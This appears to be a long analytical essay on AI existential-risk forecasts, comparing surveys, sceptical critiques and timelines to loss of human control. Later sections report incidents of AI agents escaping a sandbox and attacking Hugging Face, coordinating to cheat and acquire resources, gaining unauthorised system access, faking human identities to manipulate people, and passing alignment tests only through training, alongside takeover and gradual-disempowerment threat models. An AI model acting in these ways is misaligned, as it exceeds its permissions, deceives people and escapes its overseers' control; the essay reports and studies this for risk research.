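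This supports the sceptics' expectation that change will be slow, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that most of the risk lies after 2100. They write about the foreseeable future and make no forecast beyond it. They regard catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals as speculative, and give more attention to accidents, misuse and the concentration of power. Slow adoption also doesn't guarantee lasting safety. Electricity spread slowly too, but modern societies now depend on it. If human control depends on people supervising AI, people will still have to do it well in 2150 and 2300, when AI may be far more capable and they may have less practice at working without it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that institutions can adapt over such a long time, as they have to earlier technologies.

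### Hanson's distant descendants

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, questions whether people should expect their descendants to share their values. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he treats future AIs as descendants of humanity, which earlier writers called "mind children". People who lived a thousand years ago would find many modern beliefs shocking, and they have no control over the modern world. Hanson expects the distant future to be just as shocking to people alive today, and just as far outside their control, with or without AI. In his view, much of the fear of AI is a fear of change in general, which AI may bring sooner.

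He considers a sudden takeover by a single system very unlikely. He expects many AIs, built by competing organisations and bound by laws and contracts. Humans might gradually lose most of their share of wealth and influence, but those who owned property could live comfortably on the income from it.

Well before the recent advances, Hanson estimated that ordinary software would need two to four centuries to match humans, based on how far AI researchers thought their own fields had come in 20 years. But his view of descendants doesn't depend on this estimate. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human brains that could double in size in about a month, and a concerned participant in the 2023 study cited the book as support for explosive growth.

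Critics can object to the comparison with ancestors because children usually grow up among their parents and learn from them, whereas an AI's goals may come from mistakes in its training. A parent can also accept that children will think differently without accepting being killed by them. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against people who would call any change of values a catastrophe than against those who fear a violent takeover. He also thinks that preventing long-run change would require a powerful world government, which would bring serious dangers.

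### How far the two groups agree

Judging by their totals of 40% and 30%, the two groups seem to largely agree about the long run and differ mainly about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the groups disagreed less when considering a longer period and a broader set of outcomes. The survey makes it possible to estimate how much each change reduced the disagreement.

| Question | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio | Gap |
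|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 20 points |
| Any of the six harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27 points |
| Any of the six harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 points |

The sceptics' estimate rises 250-fold, from 0.12% to a final 30%. Including a wider list of harms multiplies their estimate for this century by about 63, and adding nine centuries multiplies the result by only about four. Most of the apparent agreement between the groups, measured by the ratio of their estimates, therefore comes from the wider list. Measured in percentage points, the gap widens with the longer list and narrows only when the period is extended.

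The groups also have different harms in mind. For the years before 2100, the sceptics' medians are about 0.06% for all three forms of extinction together, 1% for a halving of the population and 6.5% for low well-being, in which most people survive but are miserable. The concerned group's medians are 15.5%, 5% and 3%. Low well-being therefore accounts for most of the sceptics' risk in this century, while extinction accounts for about two-thirds of the concerned group's. The survey didn't include the same breakdown for the period after 2100, so the sceptics' later risk could also consist mostly of low well-being.

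This matters because low well-being need not be permanent. The survey set no minimum duration, so a global dictatorship that fell after 20 years could count, and a thousand years offers many more chances for such an episode than one century. An existential catastrophe is permanent. The sceptics' 30% is therefore only weak evidence that most of the *existential* risk comes after 2100.

Some other evidence supports that claim. Blake mentioned giving a 4% chance of extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform, far above the 0.2% Blake gave for 2100 at the start of the study. Blake also said that professional superforecasters on that platform gave far higher figures for 2200 than the study's sceptics gave for 2100. However, the platform's question may have covered causes other than AI.

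Even the totals differ more than they seem to. The sceptics' median chance of avoiding all six harms is 70%, which is higher than the answers of at least three-quarters of the concerned group.

### What counts as disempowerment over centuries

None of the six harms is a loss of power. If AI ruled permanently over people who had no say in their future but rated their lives at 8.5 out of 10, that world would fall in the survey's best category. The question about displacement measures power, but some participants said they wouldn't necessarily see displacement as bad. The study therefore has no estimate of severe disempowerment, which requires both a permanent loss of power and a harm about as grave as extinction.

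This omission might matter little over a few decades, because a rapid loss of power would probably happen by force or deception. Over several centuries, humans could also lose power gradually and partly by choice.

Sceptics in the study thought that humans and AI might develop together and gradually merge, an outcome that didn't fit the survey's categories cleanly. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper about the gradual transfer of agency to AI, presents merging as a possible defence against extinction, and against people becoming irrelevant as AI surpasses them in the activities that have given their lives meaning. The paper calls for at least as much investment in research on merging as in more conventional approaches to AI safety.

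If people freely choose each step of merging with AI, and their memories, relationships and projects continue, it would be odd to call the result a catastrophe comparable to extinction. But a worker who can't get a job without a brain implant has little freedom to refuse, and competition between countries could put whole societies in the same position. After many such steps, the human part of the combined system might have no influence on what the system does. Humans would then have lost power gradually, with no clear moment when AI took it.

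People might also deliberately hand over power to AI successors. Whether that is a catastrophe depends on the definition. It might not be one under Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, if the successors achieve what people hoped humanity would. It more easily fits the AI Impacts phrase, "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Consent makes a difference, but one generation cannot consent for all later ones. A handover that later people can reverse avoids much of this problem, because the loss of power is then not permanent.

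Changes in values are even harder to judge. Hanson is right that people in 3023 will probably have values that people today would dislike, and that this alone doesn't make their world a disaster. But it matters how they acquire those values. They might change their minds through argument and experience, as people did about slavery, or AI systems might shape their beliefs to keep them obedient. Asking people about their well-being can't distinguish the two cases, because people whom AI had trained to be content would say they were content.

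These definitions can change the estimates more than an extra century does. The sceptics' median dates imply that about half of them think displacement is at least 50% likely by 2450, yet their median probability for the six harms over the whole thousand years is only 30%. Anyone in that half who counted every displacement as a catastrophe would have to put the probability of the six harms at 50% or more. The concerned group gave a date of 2045 for displacement and a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, which suggests that many of them expect AI to displace humans without destroying them or causing an unrecoverable collapse.

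Gradual change creates a further problem for any question with a deadline. An annual risk makes sense only if the event happens in a particular year. If people hand over decisions to AI one at a time between 2050 and 2350, one forecaster might date the loss of power to 2350, when they hand over the last one. Another might date it to when people could no longer reverse the process, which might be before 2100. The two could agree about everything that will happen and still disagree about whether most of the risk lies in this century.

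## The view that century-long probabilities tell us little

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly as earlier technologies did, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should give no weight to published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They reject the assumption, made by people who argue about which century holds most of the risk, that the forecasts are good enough to compare. They don't say the chance is zero, and they accept such forecasts as academic work or as help with private decisions.

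Narayanan and Kapoor's objection starts from the principle that a government must justify its restrictions with reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept. A ban on the open release of AI models, for example, would harm some people and companies, and a probability alone would not justify it to them. If Narayanan and Kapoor announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

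### Where a probability could come from

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a group of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, people have tried using extinct animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

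A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how much dust would darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power human-level AI will need, based on guesses about the brain. Even if those guesses were right, they would only help predict when human-level AI will arrive.

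That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it very close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor found no quantitative models in the participants' written reasons, which included the idea that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and wipe out humanity by accident. Breaking the question into steps, as Carlsmith did, makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but each step still needs a probability that nobody can derive from data.

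### Why nobody can score the forecasts

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain a number but has usually been right. It is hard to build that kind of record on extinction, because the forecasts can't be checked until it is too late, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them. Forecasts with no time limit are even harder to score, because there will never be a date when "it didn't happen" can be confirmed.

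Narayanan and Kapoor add that exaggerating small risks hardly worsens a forecaster's score under ordinary scoring rules. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true chance is one in a million. It would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F scores better under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another common rule.

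These totals are so high partly because F and G answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. If both answered the same questions, and all of them concerned such rare events, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Researchers could run such a test using questions about floods, bank failures and industrial accidents. It would identify people who exaggerate small risks in general. But someone who is accurate about rare floods might still be badly wrong about AI, so the lack of a reference class is the more serious problem.

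Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described forecasting tournaments as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because feedback is slow and good substitutes for it are hard to find. The 2022 tournament used participants' predictions of one another's forecasts as a substitute. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the fifth who predicted others best gave a 0.4% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, while the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

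These results might mean that people who understand the opposing arguments end up less worried. They could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Since most participants gave low estimates, this assumption would lead people with low estimates to predict the others more accurately than people with high estimates would, whoever was right about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that the tournament's published medians now give future participants an obvious number to copy.

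### Whether percentages inflate the answers

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high, partly because people who find AI alarming are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who answers 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their own figures.

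Some general evidence supports this suspicion. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* cites several studies in which people overestimated the probability of rare events and avoided answers close to 0 or 1. Random error has a similar effect, because someone whose true estimate is 0.1% has far more room to err upwards than downwards.

The most striking evidence comes from the 2023 report on the tournament by Karger and colleagues. They asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5%. For extinction caused by AI, it was 2%. In a follow-up survey, they first showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison, including:

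- 1 in 2 that a fair coin lands on tails
- 1 in 300,000 that a person dies from lightning in their lifetime
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes US president

Participants then filled in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of each outcome. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These answers are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the first ones.

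Karger and colleagues changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. People mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, so 5% sounds low. The equivalent odds, 1 in 20, sound high because people are used to seeing odds for lottery wins and lightning strikes. Someone who thinks only that extinction is "very unlikely but possible" could choose whatever number sounds low in the format they are given. To separate the causes, researchers could show one group the rare examples as percentages and another group more common examples as odds.

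Researchers who answer 5% in the AI Impacts survey may also mean something far smaller. Grace makes four replies to this worry in the AI Impacts FAQ. The first is that someone who means one in a million would enter 0% or 1%. This answers the worry about respondents who have a tiny number in mind, but it is weaker for those who have no number in mind and are looking for one that sounds small.

Her second reply deals better with such people. Many researchers gave answers much higher than 5%, and it is hard to believe that 50% is also a confused way of writing a tiny probability. If only the answers near 5% were confused, researchers' true estimates would have a strange gap, with many above 10% and few just below it. But the gap may not be so strange, since researchers could be divided into a worried group and an unworried one.

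Third, she knew of only one study that had found the effect, and even if others confirm it, the odds answers may be no more reliable than the percentages. The odds answers were probably far too low. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which would imply about a 1 in 13,000 chance of human extinction by 2100 without any new technology. The median answer in odds was more than a thousand times lower.

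Finally, Grace replies that if the format keeps estimates high, people who think harder about AI risk should come across other rare events and lower theirs. But the researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest. This is suggestive at best, because worry about AI may have led them to think about it. Giving a random half of the researchers the odds version would be a much better test.

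Very low estimates are also open to doubt, because a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) make this point in *Probing the Improbable*, using the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as a test case. Suppose someone calculates the risk from AI as 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be 1% if it were. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the chance of a flaw. Similarly, doubt about an argument for a 95% risk would usually lower that estimate. Unreliable reasoning is therefore a reason to distrust both very high and very low estimates, though Narayanan and Kapoor apply it mainly to high ones.

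### How past forecasts turned out

Long-range forecasts from earlier decades provide little evidence about how accurate such forecasts are. Luke Muehlhauser examined them for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* and found that many were too vague to check, that the information needed to check the others could be hard to find, and that forecasters rarely said how confident they were.

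The 2022 tournament did better on all three counts, and 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
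| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. But the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, because these also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons. Both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing changes or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

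Participants' accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of each of the risks by 2100. The institute had hoped this accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it doesn't help a reader choose between 0.38% and 3% for extinction from AI.

The superforecasters' errors about AI matter because their low estimates of the danger rested partly on expecting artificial general intelligence late, if at all. But they missed all four AI results in the same direction, so the four errors count as little more than one observation. The disagreement about risk is also about more than speed, since the sceptical group in the 2023 study expected powerful AI by 2100 and still saw very little existential risk before then. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI milestones are much more feasible to forecast than extinction, but the tournament shows that even milestone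 forecasts can be badly wrong over three years.

For longer periods, the best evidence comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

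Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it well, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so a perfect score is 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known in advance. When they put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not simply raising more alarms. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and as the forecast period lengthened, everyone's errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did on proliferation.

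Tetlock and colleagues extended these trends with a fitted curve. After a little over 50 years, forecasters would do no better on borders than if they always answered 50%, while the proliferation specialists would still beat that baseline after 100 years. This is a very low bar for rare events, since always answering 0% beats it easily. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Pakistan is obviously more likely than Iceland to build a bomb, and 65% of all the answers were zero. AI forecasters have no equivalent list of countries, some with weapons programmes and most without, to work from.

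The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is a closer parallel to AI catastrophe because it had not happened since 1945.

| Within | Proliferation specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better than the others for the first two periods. If one had happened, they would have scored worse. Even perfect records on the shorter periods would not help much in judging the forecasts for the century, because the two groups nearly agree on those. Nobody knows how lucky the world was, either. If the true annual risk had been 5%, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear attack.

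### What the numbers can still do

Grace answers the whole argument by saying that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". A government that lets companies build ever stronger AI is betting that the danger is small or that it can respond in time, and one that forbids it is betting the opposite. Both are guessing about the risk even if they never state a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a guess themselves when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

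They would answer that governments can choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible advice for measures with few downsides. But as one reader of their essay replied, governments should also check that their policies are good if the risk is high. There may be no policy that is good in both cases. A long halt to AI research would be a serious loss if the danger is one in a million and probably worthwhile if it is one in five, so anyone deciding on a halt has to judge which probability is closer to the truth.

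Another reader noted that a forecast of AI catastrophe includes a guess about how hard people will work to prevent one, so a low probability does not mean the work is unnecessary. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, for example, a forecaster might put the risk of impact near zero because people would probably deflect it, but someone would still need to deflect it. Better forecasting would not solve this problem, but forecasters can avoid it by giving one figure with preventive work and another without it, as Christiano did for AI takeover. Most surveys ask for a single figure.

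Comparisons between risks may be more reliable than the figures themselves. When Karger and colleagues switched from percentages to odds, the college graduates' answers fell by a factor of more than 500,000, but their median for extinction caused by AI only went from 40% to 50% of their median for all extinction. The ratio between researchers' answers with and without a 100-year limit might also change little with the format, but it would still be misleading if researchers had ignored the length of the period.

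Stating probabilities as numbers can also reveal disagreements that words hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who would reserve the word "optimist" for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower, use this example to show that people interpret the same number differently. But without the number, the word "optimist" would have hidden how far her view was from theirs. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) analysed 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them to the broad categories analysts often use made them less accurate. Most of those forecasts covered short periods, so the finding doesn't justify reading much into the difference between 5% and 6% over a century.

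The survey answers are strongest as evidence against the claim that the people who build AI are confident it is safe. Nearly half of the researchers asked without a time limit gave a 10% chance or more of extinction or severe disempowerment. They may all be wrong about AI, and Grace says that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable". But AI researchers have no consensus that the danger doesn't exist, so a politician can't cite one to dismiss it.

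## How long it takes to get from capable AI to loss of human control

In 2023, the concerned and sceptical groups in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of existing by 2100, so they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

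This gap comes partly from different starting assumptions. The concerned group reasoned that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The history of our species fits both views, because humans came to dominate other animals but only after living among them for well over 100,000 years. AI would take much less time if it could start with the technology people have already built.

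The time until a loss of control has three parts: the time until AI matches people at cognitive work, the time that AI takes to spread through the economy and into physical machines, and the time from then until humans lose control. These can overlap, since an AI system might take control before most businesses use it. But if they come one after another and AI matches people in 2050, the other two parts must together take more than 76 years for the loss of control to come more than 100 years after 2026.

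The arrival date of powerful AI alone matters little to someone who expects the later stages to take centuries. If powerful AI arrived in 2035 instead of 2100 and nothing else changed, the sceptics' date of 2450 would move only to 2385.

### The wait for AI that matches people at cognitive work

The Forecasting Research Institute asked in the eighth wave of its expert panel, in April and May 2026, whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree by then. Assuming that it does, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039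 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because it multiplies group medians.)

Within weeks, AI nearly reached a level that the panel had forecast for the end of the year. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours.

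AI is also speeding up the research that produces better AI. From August to October 2026, a METR team examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably explains about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

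The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

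Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far greater speed-up of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. AI improves through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
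2. Better algorithms need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each. Tripling the pace with the same computing power therefore takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.
3. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

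Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But in an earlier review of Anthropic's evidence, METR (2026) warned that such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. The first two steps also magnify any error in the starting figure. If algorithms and computing power each supplied half of the earlier progress, METR's lowest estimate would imply only about 1.4 times as much labour, and its highest about 23 times. According to Cotra's subtitle, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but with figures this uncertain, it could easily be wrong by years.

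AI systems still need people for much of this research. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the tasks that agents at OpenAI completed in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. METR (2026) judged in June that Anthropic's Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

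eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even a ten-year delay would put that before the panel's median year for AGI. The panel answered before most of this evidence appeared, so its next forecasts may well give an earlier year.

### The spread of AI through the economy and into machines

Sales of AI have so far grown much faster than even enthusiasts predicted, whereas the sceptics expected adoption to be slow. Epoch AI, a research organisation, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The median forecast across all respondents for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion. It reached $30.4 billion, almost five times the level a year earlier.

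Even so, $30 billion is only about 0.03% of world output. Revenue also measures what customers pay for AI, not how much they depend on it. A company can buy AI tools for all its staff and still make every important decision as it did before.

Adoption is uneven even at the companies that build AI. OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and a tenth of its researchers each use more than $7,000 of AI a day at list prices. But most users there run agents sparingly and hesitantly, Fortune reports. They have free access to the best models and good reason to use them, so if they need time to change their habits, hospitals and courts will probably need much longer.

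The expert panel doesn't seem to expect a long delay between AGI and its effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24% with agriculture, and 11% with the rise of humans. The last two categories total 35%, well above the experts' median forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is loose, because high answers raise an average more than a median. But if the experts expected AGI to take several decades to change society, their 2040 figure should be far below their AGI figure.

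Physical work is the weakest part of the case for rapid change. The panel's definition of AGI leaves it out, and METR's measures cover software and research. Robots also take time to build, even if AI designs them. If there were 100,000 robots able to do most manual jobs, and the number doubled every year, it would take about 13 years to reach a billion. If the number doubled every three years, it would take about 40 years.

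AI may not need robots for some routes to a loss of control, though. The concerned group argued that people could act for it. Moody (2026) describes an early example from a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which AI agents created false human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. The incident shows that AI systems can attempt such deception, but it gives little evidence about whether they could keep thousands of people working for them.

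### From widespread AI to loss of control

Evidence is scarcest for the final step, loss of human control, because no AI system has come close to causing it. The best available evidence is about why current systems have not done so.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on balance in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is more a check of the company's argument than an independent investigation.

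Their reason matters more for timing than the rating. A risk that is low because models aren't capable enough will rise as they improve, unless safeguards get better at least as quickly, whereas a risk kept low by safeguards could stay low. Anthropic's own rating was "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was low for models available in mid-July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

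Researchers also have no reliable way to measure how much time is left. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on alignment tests only because training taught it to pass them. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, so a forecast that the final step will take two centuries calls for caution.

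In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the limits people had set for them. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a supposedly secure environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents moved around the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #79* (2026) that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

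Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

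These incidents support different conclusions. Moody objects to calling the agents "rogue" because the word suggests human motives and obscures other issues. This objection is strongest for the Anthropic cases, where the models had false information about their situation. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) emphasises that groups of OpenAI agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access.

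An agent's motives matter less for how long loss of control would take, since an agent that seizes computers only to finish an assigned task can still do great harm if nobody can stop it. So far people have been able to stop the agents, and four days on the internet is very far from permanent control of the world. But detection was slow. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, and the company didn't find it until August, after an earlier search had missed it.

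### A sudden takeover and a gradual loss of influence

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A *decisive* risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption. These harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

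In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slow route to loss of human control that may not involve a collapse. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated or content, much as some governments that rely on oil revenue have little reason to listen to theirs.

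Changes in one area can then speed up changes in the others. Companies that rely on AI grow richer and lobby for laws that favour it, while AI-generated media make the change seem normal. This can happen if each company or government replaces people with AI when its rivals do, even if no AI system seeks power.

A sudden takeover could follow soon after AI becomes capable enough, and might start inside an AI company before the technology has spread. If the panel's dates are right, a sudden takeover would most likely come within the next 100 years or not at all, unless people manage to hold the technology back.

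A gradual loss of human influence would come from the spread of AI, so it can't happen much faster than adoption. Slow adoption therefore makes an early loss of control by this route much less likely, but not an eventual one. If companies and governments take 120 years to hand over most decisions, the same process ends in the 22nd century.

OpenAI's figures show on a small scale how human oversight can weaken as agents do more of the work. The company stresses that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But at 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, a researcher who only checked agents' work could spend about 2.6 hours on each agent-workday. At 30 to one, that would fall to 16 minutes. People could formally remain in charge while knowing less and less about what they were approving.

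Both routes face serious objections. A sudden takeover has to succeed against people who also have powerful AI and control the electricity and computer chips that AI needs, and a failed attempt would warn everyone. These are good reasons to doubt that a slightly superhuman system could take over alone. They are weaker if the AI systems guarding against a takeover help the system they are supposed to stop, or if one company's internal models are far ahead of everyone else's. METR's findings make such a lead more plausible, because a company improving its models twice as fast as before can pull further ahead in a few months.

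It is hard to explain why the gradual route would lead humanity as a whole to lose control of AI systems that do what they are told. If AI obeys its owners, the owners keep their power. Most other people might lose their jobs and political influence, which could be terrible, but a few humans would still rule.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would push the owners aside too. A company whose directors insist on understanding every decision would lose to one that lets AI decide, and an army might lose for the same reason. This argument holds only if AI acting alone greatly outperforms people working with AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. It also depends on governments being unable to agree on rules that bind all competitors, though they have done so for child labour and some weapons. A gradual process would give governments decades to try the same for AI, but they might not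 recognise the danger until the people affected had too little influence left to demand a change.

### The test for 2030

The participants and organisers of the 2023 study came up with about 250 ideas for early tests, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. They were looking for questions whose answers would most change people's estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

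The question suited both sides. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments about AI but said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Several more years of progress without such abilities would reassure the concerned group.

Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or about 5%. This is partly because a consistent forecaster's present estimate is already an average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. The expected gap between two people can therefore shrink only if they disagree about how likely each answer is.

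For example, a concerned forecaster might see a 60% chance that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities, and put the risk of catastrophe at 30% if they do and 5% if they don't. Their present estimate is then 20%. A sceptic might see a 20% chance of the same finding, and put the risk at 0.4% with it and 0.05% without it, for a present estimate of 0.12%. If evaluators do find the abilities, the sceptic's estimate more than triples, but the gap between the two forecasters grows from about 20 percentage points to almost 30. If they don't, the gap narrows to about 5 points.

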